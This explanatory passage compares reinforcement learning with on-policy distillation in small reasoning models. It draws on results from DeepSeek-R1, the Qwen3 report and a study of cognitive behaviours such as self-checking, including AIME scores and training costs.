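Small reasoning models allow a more direct comparison of learning from a teacher with learning by trial and error. Their rewards depend on checkable answers, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and involve no human judgement, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about human feedback.

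The Chinese company DeepSeek made the comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), starting both times from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar test on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's answers. AIME is the mathematics competition used in the experiments on partial credit.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | Training effort |
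|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | Over 10,000 steps |
| Qwen 32B, imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | About 800,000 examples |
| Qwen3 8B, before the last stage | 55.0% | – |
| Qwen3 8B, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3 8B, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU-hours |

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. The student then trains to match them. It gets guidance at every token, whereas the reinforcement learning runs gave one reward for a whole answer. This more detailed feedback helps explain why distillation scored higher with a tenth of the computing time, though that comparison leaves out the computing time used to train the teacher.

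Alibaba also gave the 8-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each problem. Before the last stage, it solved 90.0% of the problems at least once. Reinforcement learning left that figure unchanged, and distillation raised it to 93.3%. This fits the theory that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model gives answers it can already produce, while learning from a teacher model can add new ones. However, the 3.3-point difference is only one problem out of 30.

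A model sometimes needs very little from a stronger one. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models with 3 billion parameters to combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 about 30%. Before training, Qwen2.5 already tended to check its work and go back after a mistake, while Llama 3.2 rarely did.

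The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on a stronger model's example solutions, which showed these habits. After that, reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen2.5's level. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama 3.2 can't have gained mainly by copying solutions. Further pretraining on mathematical text chosen for the same habits had a similar effect. Llama 3.2 had mostly lacked habits that a modest amount of data could teach, but a team that had seen only the first run could have concluded that it was too weak for the method.
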